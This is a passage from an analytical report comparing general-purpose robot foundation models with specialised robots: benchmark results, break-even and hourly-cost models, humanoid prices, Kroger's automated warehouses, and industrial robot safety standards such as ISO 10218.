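In Toyota's study, the foundation model did reasonably well without fine-tuning on tasks included in its pretraining, succeeding at least some of the time on every one. Its average results on the simulated tasks were not clearly different from those of the models trained from scratch, so one network could do the work of 16. On real robots under ordinary conditions, it did worse than the models trained from scratch. The team thinks this was partly because the model, which had a small text encoder, did not always follow its instructions. The team expected the model to fail on unfamiliar tasks without fine-tuning, so it left that version out of its main comparison on those tasks. A separate experiment tested models without fine-tuning on five unfamiliar simulated tasks and scored them on how many steps they completed. The amount of pretraining data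 clearly affected their scores.

Fine-tuning greatly improved π0.5, which Physical Intelligence designed to do household tasks in homes outside its training data. In *FIERCE*, Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran it on a real robot arm that had to put a peg in a hole and stack cups. The released model succeeded 45% of the time on average, and fine-tuning it on successful attempts at the two tasks raised that to 80%. Without training on industrial data, π0.5 completed no trials on the simulated production lines of LIBERO-Industry, which are further from its original training.

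Newer general models may need less help to match specialists. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later general model from Physical Intelligence. According to Tan and colleagues, its reported performance on selected tasks is comparable to that of specialist policies trained by trial and error. If this held for most tasks, developers would have much less reason to make specialists, but the result doesn't show how often a specialist would do better on other tasks.

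The choice of tasks can easily decide such a comparison. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem by letting evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and settings. Each evaluator ran two unnamed policies one after the other from the same starting point and recorded which did better. The team compared seven general policies this way and then ran all seven on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The ranking from the paired comparisons was closer to the full results than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. However, RoboArena included no specialist policies, so it cannot show whether a specialist would beat the best general model.

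### Where a narrow model wins or nearly wins

Robot hands with several fingers are difficult for foundation models because most training data comes from simple grippers. *DexJoCo* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 11 simulated tasks for such hands, including hammering a nail, using tongs and watering a plant. Every model was trained on 100 human demonstrations per task. The two foundation models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, had also been pretrained, while the other three started from scratch. One test varied only the position of the objects and the height of the table. The other also varied the cameras, lighting and tabletop, and for that test the models were trained on data with the same kind of variety.

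| Model | Pretraining | Success with positions changed | Success with appearance changed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 54.1% | 40.3% |
| Diffusion Policy, transformer version | No | 50.4% | 20.0% |
| Diffusion Policy, convolutional version | No | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Yes | 40.2% | 30.5% |
| ACT | No | 35.5% | 22.7% |

The transformer version of Diffusion Policy has about 100 million parameters. When the scene looked the same, its success rate was within four points of π0.5's and ten points higher than GR00T N1.5's. It took about 34 milliseconds to plan one arm's next movements, compared with 85 for π0.5. When the scene's appearance changed, its success rate fell to half that of π0.5. This fits Toyota's finding that broad training helps most when conditions vary.

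On some individual tasks, a small model had a much larger advantage. The convolutional version used tongs successfully 57% of the time, against 24% for π0.5, and unlocked a tablet 52% of the time, against 36%. The team suspects that the way this model takes in camera images makes it better at fine movements. A factory that needed only one of those skills would do better with the small model, at least while its cameras and lighting stayed the same.

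In another experiment, the team fine-tuned π0.5 after randomizing the weights in the part that outputs movements. The model's average barely changed, from 54.1% to 53.6%, so what it had learned about moving grippers in pretraining was apparently of little use for controlling a hand. Its advantage probably came from how it processed images, which would also explain why it held up better when the scene looked different.

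Fine-tuned models may also lose some of the flexibility people expect from a general model. The team fine-tuned π0.5 to type single-digit passcodes on a tablet and then gave it instructions such as "two" or "1+1". It typed 2 about 35% of the time whether the correct answer was 1, 2 or 4. Its answers for "two" looked fairly good only because it typed 2 more often than any other digit.

Lee, Heo and Yang (2026), in *UniDex-ViTac*, found a much larger gap in favour of specialists. They trained ten specialist policies in simulation, each to grasp and lift one object with a four-fingered hand, and then used recordings of the successful attempts to train one generalist for all ten objects. A trial counted as a success if the hand lifted the object at least 20 centimetres and held it for three seconds. The specialists succeeded 94.3% of the time on average and the generalist 68.3%, a gap of 26 percentage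 points. The gap was under four points for a bottle of bleach but almost 47 for a mug.

The simulator gave the specialists information that a real robot would lack: the object's exact position, weight and friction, and a recording of how a person had moved the same object. The generalist had only a cloud of points from a depth camera, its joint positions and a yes-or-no touch signal from each fingertip. Part of the gap therefore comes from this difference in information, not from how many objects each policy had to handle.

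A less publicised run in the same paper better indicates how much performance drops when one policy has to handle many objects. Lee and colleagues trained a single policy by trial and error on all ten objects, with the same inputs as the specialists and as many training updates as all ten specialists combined. It ended at 56.0%, much worse than the specialists, even with the extra information. The result comes from a single run without pretraining, so a foundation model might lose less.

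The specialists were used to produce training data and could not do real work, because they needed inputs that no camera could supply. On a real robot, the generalist lifted objects in 73 of 110 trials, including 31 of 50 with objects it had never trained on. Its only skill is grasping and lifting, so by industrial standards it would count as a specialist in warehouse picking.

### Practising one task or many

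A policy can improve beyond its demonstrations through reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries a task repeatedly and training makes the movements that lead to success more likely. Developers usually apply this to one task at a time. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens when a general policy practises many tasks together.

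The experiments started with π0.5, which picked up the chosen objects in simulated homes about 30% of the time. It then practised on 1 to 144 tasks, each pairing an object with a room, in ten rounds of 20 attempts per task. In the simplest method, the model learned to imitate its own successful attempts. The other methods also trained a critic, a separate network that estimates how well the attempt will go after each possible movement. The robot could then choose the best of 32 candidate movements, or the model itself could be trained to produce movements the critic rated highly.

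Policies trained on one task did slightly better on that task, on average, than policies trained on many. This advantage seemed larger in LIBERO, the household benchmark from which LIBERO-Industry was built. But the specialists lost other skills, and were worse at picking up unfamiliar objects after training on a single task than before.

Practising many tasks had the opposite effect when the researchers used a critic. Success rose by up to 58 percentage points for familiar kinds of object in new rooms, and by up to 39 points for new kinds of object. For example, the robot got better at picking up forks and knives after practising with spatulas, which need a similar grip. Practising with one object in many rooms hardly helped with new objects, whereas practising with many objects helped with both new objects and new rooms. With one of the methods, a single run on 16 tasks also needed 2.9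 times fewer training steps than 16 separate runs for a similar improvement.

The benefit did not extend to every object. With the method that worked best overall, success on wine bottles stayed at about 12% even after 144 training tasks, well below where π0.5 started. In LIBERO, where the tasks have less in common, practice on more tasks reduced forgetting but did not improve the policy on unfamiliar tasks. All the experiments were in simulation, and the detailed results on new objects concern picking things up. A company with a thousand picking robots could use them to improve one shared policy, but the study gives little reason to expect that picking practice would help with soldering.

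Tan and colleagues used a general model only as a starting point. Their method, FIERCE, first trains a small policy to imitate successful attempts, including ones by a general model. The small policy then practises on the real robot, while a larger evaluator model watches and scores each movement. In simplified form, the reward is

r = R − ρt − βf + α(γp′ − p)

where *R* is a reward or penalty for the final outcome, given only when the attempt ends, and *t* is the time the movement took. The evaluator estimates *f*, the risk that the attempt will eventually fail, and *p* and *p′*, the progress before and after the movement. The discount factor *γ* makes later progress count for less, and *ρ*, *β* and *α* set the weight of each part.

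The risk term is useful because apparent progress can be misleading. If a robot pushes a crooked connector towards its socket, it appears to get closer to the goal but may jam the connector. Pulling back to straighten it looks like a setback. In the two real tasks, the small policy averaged 92% with the risk term, 85% without it, and 34% from imitation alone.

The small policy also beat the fine-tuned π0.5, reaching 92% compared with 80%. It responded in about 22 milliseconds, compared with about 94 for π0.5, so it could run on cheaper hardware. After training, the factory no longer needs the general model or the evaluator.

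The comparison favours the small policy, though, because it practised on the real robot for 300 attempts per task, while π0.5 only imitated successful attempts. Korniak and colleagues' results suggest that π0.5 would also have improved with practice. Each figure comes from a single training run on two tasks, so the 12-point lead could shrink or disappear in a repeat. The difference in speed is more certain, because it follows from the size of the models.

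### General training, narrow deployment

These experiments suggest that developers commonly train robot policies broadly and then specialise them, so the deployed robot runs a policy for one task. Generalist fine-tunes GEN-1 for each job, Figure made a separate policy for each chore, and FIERCE discards the general model altogether. Specialists without broad training remain competitive where the scene never changes, but they quickly fall behind when it does.

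In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of an online platform that offers fine-tuning as a service, described in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). A customer uploads recordings from its own robots, and the company's computers use them to fine-tune a copy of the general model for that customer's application. The customer's robots then send camera images over the internet and receive movement commands back.

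The early applications differ widely. Actor, which automates heavy machinery, has a wheel loader in Utah that scoops material into a dump truck with nobody in the loader's cab. Almond, a San Francisco robot maker, uses a two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers that go into the same model of robot. Its team had a working policy after four days with the service. Chef Robotics, which predicted that robots would share intelligence but keep specialised bodies, is also among the first users.

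The announcement doesn't include success rates or the number of interventions, so it is evidence of how developers work rather than of how well the robots perform. Some users also had trouble with their network connections, which is a serious problem when a robot's policy runs in a distant data centre. Physical Intelligence's description of the work shows that somebody still has to go through the same cycle for each job. Whether the problem was an inside-out garment or a part in the wrong position, developers collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it on the robot and used the failures to decide what to record next.

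Narrow robots do come first in the workplace, and so far general models have mostly made them easier to build. But the order is already partly reversed in training, because a growing number of one-task policies begin as general models. Zhu's sequence, in which developers build generalist models and then specialise them, describes current practice better than a progression from narrow machines to broad ones.

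A robot with narrow policies can also do more than one job. Figure used the same type of humanoid for all three chores, with a separate policy for each. A factory could in principle store several specialist policies and load the one it needs, so that the same robot tends a lathe in the morning and packs boxes in the afternoon. The robot would be general-purpose only if adding a job took little engineering. Four days of work on a policy is short by industrial standards, but it doesn't include work on the gripper and fixtures, or the thousands of trials needed to show whether the new policy is reliable enough.

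The amount of data needed for each job is also falling. Generalist says that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data, and Helix 2.5 needed half as much as Helix 02. If a model needed only one demonstration to learn a job, fine-tuned and general models would differ little in practice. GEN-1 still needs about an hour of robot data for a simple task, and Generalist doesn't expect it to work on every task.

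## When is a single-purpose machine cheaper than a general one?

A single-purpose machine is usually cheaper if its job stays the same for years and keeps it busy. If jobs change often, a general robot may cost less, because its owner can reuse the hardware and should need less engineering for each change. The break-even point depends mostly on integration costs and on how many general robots it takes to match one single-purpose machine.

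### A break-even model

Suppose a factory has *n* jobs to automate, one after another, over a machine's life. A specialised machine costs *K_s*, and integrating it costs *E_s* for each job. General robots cost *K_g* each, and the factory needs *r* of them to match the specialised machine's output. Setting them up costs *E_g* for each job, and the extra human help they need over their life costs *H*. The totals are

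specialised: K_s + nE_s

general: rK_g + nE_g + H

If *E_s* is larger than *E_g*, the general robots are cheaper when

n > (rK_g + H − K_s) / (E_s − E_g).

In an illustrative case, a specialised machine costs $150,000, plus $200,000 of integration for each job. Four general robots at $100,000 each match its output, and each job costs $20,000 to set up. If the general robots never need human help, the two options break even at about 1.4 jobs, so the general robots are cheaper from the second job. If help costs $300,000, roughly the cost of one full-time American warehouse worker for five years, the break-even point rises to just over three jobs. The specialised machine then costs $750,000 for three jobs and the general robots $760,000, while for four jobs the totals are $950,000 and $780,000.

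The table starts from the version with $300,000 of human help, changes one input at a time, and shows the job from which the general robots become cheaper.

| Input | Starting value | If halved | If doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration per job, specialised | $200,000 | 7th | 2nd |
| General robots needed | 4 | 2nd | 6th |
| Price of each general robot | $100,000 | 2nd | 6th |
| Human help | $300,000 | 3rd | 5th |
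| Price of the specialised machine | $150,000 | 4th | 3rd |
| Setup per job, general | $20,000 | 3rd | 4th |

The price of the specialised machine makes little difference. Speed matters as much as price, because a robot that works half as fast has to cost half as much. The general robots' setup cost matters little while it is small, but at $150,000 per job the robots would be cheaper only from the twelfth job. If they needed as much integration as the specialised machine, they would never make up for a higher starting cost.

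Reuse also saves money only if the jobs can be done at different times. A factory that runs all its jobs at once, all day, has to buy four general robots for each job. With the figures above, each job would then cost $420,000 with general robots, even without human help, compared with $350,000 with a specialised machine. But if each job takes only a few hours a day, the same four robots could rotate between jobs, while each job would still need its own specialised machine. The general robots would then be cheaper from the third job, even with $300,000 of human help.

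### Robot prices

Prices differ more than tenfold, even among humanoids. The figure for Digit comes from Agility's stock market filing, as reported by Crowe, and the other figures come from Rivière and Denain.

| Robot | Type | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | Small humanoid | $13,500 |
| 1X Neo | Humanoid for homes | $20,000, or $500 a month |
| Figure 03 | Humanoid | $130,000 |
| Agility Digit | Humanoid for warehouses and factories | about $200,000 |
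| Boston Dynamics Stretch | Specialised box unloader | $300,000–500,000 (estimate) |

The average humanoid is much cheaper than Digit. IDC put sales in the first half of 2026 at more than $740 million for nearly 25,000 robots, according to IT之家, or about $29,600 each. Revenue grew more slowly than shipments, so the average price fell by about a fifth in a year. At $29,600 each, four robots would cost less than the specialised machine in the example, and if they needed no human help, they would be cheaper from the first job. But most of these robots went to research, shows and data collection, so the average is a poor guide to the price of a robot that can work in a factory.

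Digit has worked in factories and warehouses, but it costs far more than the general robot in the example. One Digit costs $380,000 over five years, including $36,000 a year for software and maintenance but excluding setup. If two Digits matched the specialised machine, they would be cheaper from the fourth job if they needed no human help, and from the sixth if they needed $300,000 worth. So far, Digit has mostly moved totes and bins, and nobody has published the cost of taking one robot through six different jobs.

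### What an hour of robot work costs

A customer can also lease a Digit for about $8,500 a month, plus a deployment fee of $25,000. Over the five years that Agility expects a robot to last, this comes to $535,000, compared with $400,000 for a customer who buys one. The extra $135,000 pays for financing and compensates Agility for the risk that the robot wears out early or becomes obsolete. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), a post on an investment fund's blog, Agility's managers used a similar figure in an illustration for investors, about $500,000 of revenue per robot over five years.

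To compare a robot with a worker, a buyer needs the cost of the robot time that replaces one hour of human work:

c = A / (hs)

Here *A* is the robot's annual cost, *h* the hours it works in a year and *s* its speed relative to a person. A leased Digit costs about $107,000 a year, including a fifth of the deployment fee, according to Rojas (2026) in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*. The lease costs the same however much the robot works.

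| Hours worked per week | Cost if Digit matches a person's speed | Cost if it is half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $51 | $103 |
| 68 | $30 | $61 |
| 120 | $17 | $34 |

Agility compares these costs with a worker who earns $30.50 an hour including benefits. If Digit works as fast as a person, it becomes cheaper than the worker at about 68 hours of work a week. At half that speed, it would have to work about 135 of the week's 168 hours.

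The wage in Agility's comparison may also be too high for many warehouses. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, puts the US median wage for people who move materials by hand at about $18.38 an hour, or $24 to $28 with taxes and benefits or an agency's markup. At that cost, Digit has to work 300 to 350 hours a month, or about two shifts a day. Sankar, a venture investor who writes about financing robot fleets, warns that customers who run fewer shifts may not renew their leases after three years.

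Agility has not published how many totes Digit moves in an hour, so nobody outside the company and its customers can tell which column of the table applies. Rojas reports that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. In tests, Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, reached 96% of a person's pace at warehouse tasks such as assembling kits of parts, according to 蕃新聞's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). GXO, the logistics company that uses Digit in Georgia, has signed a letter of intent to lease up to 1,000 Apollos over four years, but only if they meet agreed targets for productivity and safety. GXO has run Digit since 2023, so its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, is better placed than most forecasters to judge the return on humanoids. He has said that they have not yet produced a clear one, and according to Nexithon Technologies, he expects one in a couple of years.

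Batteries limit how many hours a robot can work. An earlier Digit spent twice as long working as charging, according to The Robot Report, which allows 16 hours of work a day, too few for two ten-hour shifts. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports Agility's claim that the new Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine, which would allow almost 22 hours. If customers see the same performance, the number of shifts a warehouse runs will limit the robot's hours more than the battery does.

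Agility's assumption of a five-year working life is harder to check. In 2025 the company wrote down the value of its robots and other equipment by $2.8 million, and these assets stood at $15.9 million at the end of the year. Sankar suspects that Agility retired older robots early, though the filing doesn't identify which assets lost value. If a Digit bought by a customer lasted three years instead of five, its annual cost would rise from $80,000 to about $109,000.

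Other estimates of the hourly cost are much lower. Rojas cites $2 from the consultancy Roland Berger and $10 to $12 from the bank JPMorgan. The $2 figure leaves out the largest expense, buying or leasing the robot, and assumes large-scale production, so it is closer to a forecast of running costs than to a price a warehouse could pay today.

### Integration costs more than the machine

The consultancy BCG estimates that setup and re-engineering make up about 75% of the lifetime cost of a conventional robot installation, or about three times everything else combined. At that ratio, a $150,000 machine would need about $450,000 of integration work, enough for a little over two jobs at the example's $200,000 each. The example's figures are therefore plausible, although BCG's ratio is an average across many kinds of installation.

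BCG also estimates that better software could cut setup and re-engineering costs by up to half. Cameras and trained vision models can find parts that once needed custom fixtures, and engineers can test a new arrangement in simulation. In the example, if the specialised machine's integration cost is halved, the general robots become cheaper at the seventh job instead of the fourth, even if their own setup cost is halved too. Advances in AI could therefore strengthen the case for specialised machines, because they cost more to integrate. BCG advises companies on automation and has an interest in showing that it is worth investing in now, but its argument is consistent with how developers already use foundation models to build one-task robots.

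The example's setup cost for the general robots may be too low. Agility charges $20,000 per robot to deploy a purchased Digit. If it charged that fee again for each new job, moving four robots would cost $80,000, and they would be cheaper than single-purpose machines only from the fifth job. Older Digits also have to work behind physical barriers, which add to the cost. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said a warehouse can't install 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. Digit 5's sensors and safety controls are meant to remove that expense.

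### The case for specialised machines

Every joint, motor and sensor adds to a robot's price, so a buyer with one job shouldn't pay for joints that the job doesn't use. A typical industrial robot has four to six independent movements, whereas a humanoid can have more than 100, according to Brady (2026) in *GXO CEO*. In *Beyond the humanoid hype* (2025), Romain Moulin, who runs the warehouse robot maker Exotec, compares a $1,000 dishwasher with a humanoid that costs $50,000 to $250,000 and says the dishwasher washes dishes faster.

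Moulin also argues that copying people sets too low a target. Even if a humanoid picked items from shelves as quickly as a worker, a warehouse could speed up the work by redesigning it, for example by having machines bring the shelves to the picker. Exotec sells specialised warehouse robots, so Moulin has an interest in this conclusion. But Amazon reached a similar conclusion as a buyer. In 2012 it paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, which made shelf-carrying robots, and it went on to invest heavily in specialised machines.

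The dishwasher is a favourable example, though. It costs $1,000 partly because manufacturers make one design in very large numbers, and it needs little installation. A custom workcell has neither advantage. The cable-soldering system in Pohang, for example, took more than a year of development and integration for one job. Stretch, which does only one kind of work, may cost more than two Digits. The dishwasher argument therefore applies best to standard machines that many customers can use with few changes, such as shelf carriers and parcel sorters.

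A dishwasher also does only part of the job, since someone has to clear the table, load the racks and put the plates away. Many workers in automated factories do similar work between machines, and so does Digit at GXO. A general robot could be worth buying for these leftover jobs even where specialised machines do everything else more cheaply.

For simple warehouse moves, a purpose-built machine may be much cheaper than a humanoid. Desai (2026) estimates that each move costs $0.035 with a purpose-built machine and $0.53 to $1.05 with a humanoid. Desai, a blogger, calculated these figures from published trial data, and small changes in speed or hours would change them considerably. Even if the humanoid estimate were five times too high, the purpose-built machine would still be cheaper.

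Specialised machines don't always pay for themselves quickly. Moulin says that most makers of purpose-built robots promise a payback period of about five years. Nexithon Technologies mentions an estimate of 18 months for robots from Aitu that separate pieces of fabric for sewing. A factory that expects to change its products within two years could justify buying the fabric robots but not a machine with a five-year payback, unless it could reuse most of the equipment.

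### The case for general robots

Mass production is the main reason to expect general robots to become cheaper. A general design could sell to every industry, so its maker could spread design costs over more units than the maker of a specialised machine, who sells hundreds or thousands. According to Sankar, the parts for one of Agility's Digit robots cost about $150,000 at launch. Agility aims to reduce that to $75,000 when it makes 1,000 a year and $30,000 when it makes 10,000. To get from the first target to the second, each doubling of annual output would have to cut the cost of parts by about a quarter.

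Agility is far from that scale. It has built about ten Digit 5s, in a factory designed for up to 10,000 robots a year, according to Nexithon Technologies. In 2025 its cost of goods sold was two and a half times its sales. To reach the first target, it would have to build 1,000 robots at launch prices, buying $150 million of parts before most of the rental income arrives. Chinese makers are ahead on volume. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), and China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reports that prices are falling as production grows.

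Customers will benefit from lower manufacturing costs only if competition forces prices down. Sankar calculates that at $8,500 a month, Agility would recover the cost of a $30,000 robot in about four months. The warehouse's hourly cost would stay the same. GXO has some bargaining power because it is running pilots with five humanoid makers.

Bain, another consultancy, emphasises that factories, warehouses and kitchens already suit human bodies. A humanoid could take on many different tasks using the same aisles, shelves and tools as a worker, so the owner would not have to rebuild the site. Bain, which sells advice on adopting new technology, expects robots to rival or beat the cost of human labour across a wide range of physical tasks within five years. Yet it tells most companies that it is too soon to commit much capital, and that advice is more useful to a buyer than the forecast. Bain's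 argument about buildings depends on robots being able to share aisles with people, which customers could not allow the earlier Digits to do.

Reuse is most clearly valuable where products change often, as on the Hangzhou bearing line, where some orders are too small to justify new fixtures for each part. A general robot might also keep some value when a product line ends, because its owner could move it to another site or sell it. But Sankar assumes no resale market for first-generation humanoids, so buyers can't count on selling theirs for now.

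Rivière and Denain suggest that cheaper, more general robots could open automation to small firms that can't afford a custom assembly line. This argument is strong for a cheap robot that a firm can buy outright, but weak for today's leases, because the firms that most need a flexible machine are often the ones that would run it for the fewest hours. A small workshop that runs one shift would pay about $51 an hour for a Digit, three times as much as a warehouse that runs it for 120 hours a week.

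Rivière and Denain also describe a reason to doubt that more general robots would add much to manufacturing. On one view, factories have already divided their work into repetitive tasks for machines and tasks that need human judgement, so few jobs remain that a robot could take over just by having better hands. If so, a general robot would have to compete for work that specialised machines already do well. Small firms and short production runs are the main exceptions.

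GXO is buying both kinds of machine. It plans to install robot arms, automatic sorters and mobile robots that carry pallets at major American sites from early 2027, according to 蕃新聞. The first large group of Apollo humanoids would not arrive until the end of that year.

### Kroger's automated warehouses

In 2018 the American supermarket chain Kroger agreed to build automated warehouses with Ocado, a British company whose robots assemble online grocery orders. Kroger planned 20 of them, according to Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B*. In November 2025, with eight in operation, it announced it would close three. It expected about $2.6 billion in charges from the closures and the weak results of the wider network. It also agreed to pay Ocado $350 million, as Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses* reports.

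The robots could do the job. Ocado has run a successful business with the same model in Britain, and Kroger kept five of its centres open. Kroger's online sales had also grown by more than 10% for five quarters in a row, but its online business still lost money, according to warehouseautomation.ca's *Why Kroger Is Closing Three of Its Ocado Automated Fulfillment Centers?*.

The trouble was that too few orders passed through each building. Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive who now advises retailers, told Grocery Dive that the centres stood outside cities, where not enough people ordered and drivers had to travel a long way. The cost of an order from such a centre is

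cost per order = F/Q + p + d

where *F* is the centre's fixed cost for a year, *Q* the number of orders, *p* the remaining cost of assembling an order and *d* the cost of delivering it. Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed cost is $30 million a year and that the robots save $12 of labour per order compared with picking in a shop. With 3 million orders, the fixed cost is $10 per order and the centre saves money. With 1.5 million, it is $20, and the centre loses $8 on every order even if the robots never make a mistake.

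A centre can attract more orders by serving a larger area, but then the vans drive further and customers wait longer. Kroger had counted on shoppers accepting slower delivery in return for reasonable prices. Instead, American delivery companies such as Instacart and DoorDash grew quickly, some offering delivery in 30 minutes. Kroger turned to its more than 2,700 supermarkets, which were already close to customers, and to delivery companies whose workers pick the goods from the shelves. It expected the changes to improve its online profits by about $400 million in 2026.

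Forecasting demand is especially hard when a project takes years to build. Tom Andersson, a warehouse automation analyst at the research company STIQ, said in The Irish Times' *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* that an automated warehouse "needs to have minimum throughput to make money" and that planning can take three years. Kroger committed to its automated centres before the pandemic, and online grocery shopping later grew less than the industry had predicted. By the time the company knew how many orders each centre would receive, it had spent most of the money.

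General robots could reduce this risk if a company could start with ten, add more as orders grew and move them if demand fell. A shop could also use them without a new building. But each robot would still need enough work to justify its cost. A leased Digit costs about $107,000 a year whether it moves 100 totes a day or 1,000, and a robot picking groceries in a shop would have to compete with the gig workers Kroger now relies on. Where orders are dense and steady, a specialised warehouse can still be cheaper. Chain Store Age reports that Kroger will keep using automated centres where demand is high, while it tries smaller systems inside busy shops.

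## How is a robot shown to be safe when its task is not fixed?

Factories make general-purpose robots safe mainly by giving them fixed tasks or keeping people away from them. Engineers who approve an industrial robot start from a description of its job, and they have no accepted way yet to show that a robot is safe beside people whatever job it is given. Repeating the safety assessment every time the job changes would reduce the savings from reusing a general-purpose robot.

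### How engineers approve an industrial robot

The manufacturer of a robot arm and the integrator, the firm that sets it up at the site, assess the risks themselves, usually following ISO 10218. A factory doesn't normally need a government inspector to approve the arm before it starts work. ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised it in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot's design. Part 2 covers the finished application and its workcell, with an emphasis on risk assessment, according to The Robot Report.

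Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot on its own as "an incomplete machine". Many of the hazards depend on the gripper, the parts and the surroundings, so the full assessment has to wait until somebody gives the robot a job. For an arm that moves heavy castings from a machine to a rack, the steps are:

1. Define the task and its limits. The integrator writes down which castings the arm will move, how fast and how far, and who will come near it. This includes foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching in to free a jammed part.
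2. List the hazards. The arm could crush someone against the rack, or the gripper could drop a casting.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the injury and its probability.
4. Add safeguards. The integrator might limit the arm's speed, put a fence around it and fit a switch that stops it when the gate opens.
5. Verify them. Engineers measure how long the arm takes to stop, open the gate while it is moving, and check whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

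European law requires much the same process. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, also sets an order for the safeguards. The manufacturer must first try to remove a hazard through design, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training.

Engineers give each safety function, such as the gate switch, a performance level from a to e, based on how often it may fail in a way that leaves people unprotected.

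| Performance level | Dangerous failures allowed |
|---|---|
| a | fewer than 1 in 10,000 hours |
| b | fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours |
| c | fewer than 1 in about 330,000 hours |
| d | fewer than 1 in 1 million hours |
| e | fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |

A million hours is about 114 years of nonstop operation. Engineers can't test a switch for that long, so they calculate the figure from failure data on its components. For the higher levels, they usually duplicate circuits so that one broken part doesn't disable the function.

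Earlier robot standards required level d for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, which sells safety software, the 2025 revision lists almost every conceivable safety function of an industrial robot application and suggests a level for each. A designer can accept the suggested level or carry out a more detailed risk assessment.

The American counterpart is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which A3, the trade association behind it, describes as the national adoption of both parts of ISO 10218. The standard also has a third part for companies that use robots, because ISO standards don't cover users' duties, as Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* explains.

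The safety assessment is getting longer even for robots with fixed tasks. ANSI, the American standards institute, says Part 2 of ISO 10218 grew from 72 pages to 223 in the revision. IDEC, which sells industrial safety devices, says the list of significant hazards grew from three pages to eight.

### Fences, separation distances and force limits

A fence is the simplest safeguard, and it works for almost any task. The owner can change the robot's program and people outside are just as protected, as long as the robot can't reach over the fence or throw something through it. But people sometimes have to go inside. Fortune (2019) described an Amazon employee who entered a fenced area of wheeled robots to pick up fallen goods. The employee's belt made the nearest robots stop and the others slow down or change their routes.

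Speed-and-separation monitoring does something similar without a fence. Sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. The minimum distance is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + C + Z

where *v_h* is the person's walking speed, *v_r* the robot's speed towards the person, *t_r* the time the system takes to react, *t_s* the time the robot takes to stop and *b* the distance it travels while stopping. *C* allows for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect them, and *Z* for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

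Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot moves at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 metres, while the robot covers 0.1 metres before it starts braking and 0.15 metres while it brakes. The minimum distance is therefore 0.89 metres, before the allowances for reach and sensor error. An allowance of 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm would almost double it.

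The distance also depends on what the robot is carrying. If a heavy load doubled the stopping time and stopping distance, the 0.89 metres would become 1.52.

Another approach lets the robot touch people but limits how hard it can press or strike them. ISO covered such collaborative robots in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, until it moved the contents into ISO 10218 in 2025. The revision also sorts robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements, and ANSI notes that it includes a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. Force limits let people and robots share a workspace, but the robot usually has to move more slowly and carry lighter loads.

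### How an open task weakens the assessment

When a robot's task is not fixed, the integrator can't complete the first step, and the list of hazards is open-ended. If a robot may do 50 tasks with 200 kinds of object in 10 areas, there are 100,000 combinations. Many share hazards, so engineers could assess the worst case instead: the heaviest object, the longest tool and the busiest area. But the robot would then have to carry a paper cup as cautiously as a steel bar, unless it could reliably tell which it was holding.

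The object in the gripper may be the hazard. If a robot presses with a force of 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms, through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres, the pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre. Through a blade edge with an area of 0.01 square centimetres, it is 10,000. A force limit that makes an empty gripper harmless is therefore not enough when the gripper holds a knife. A two-metre pipe also extends the hazard far beyond the gripper, so a separation distance measured from the gripper is too short.

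ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), excludes loads that can be dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal, acids and radioactive materials. The integrator of a single-purpose cell knows whether the cell will handle acid and can look for rules that cover it, but a general-purpose robot might pick up a bottle of acid that was on the wrong shelf.

Learned policies also make verification harder. An engineer can run a scripted arm slowly and watch every movement in its program. A learned policy responds to camera images that can vary endlessly, and its millions or billions of parameters are not instructions an engineer can check line by line.

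Testing can't make up for this at the levels that safety functions need. Under the 3/n rule for clean trials, applied to hours of operation, a group of robots would need a combined three million hours without a dangerous failure to match performance level d on test evidence alone. That would take one robot about 340 years of nonstop operation. The 65,000 hours that Agility reported for its Digit robots would have to grow 46-fold, with no changes to the software during that time.

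Each model update may also reopen the assessment, but European law doesn't require a full reassessment every time. Under the European Union's regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires extra guards that involve changing the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

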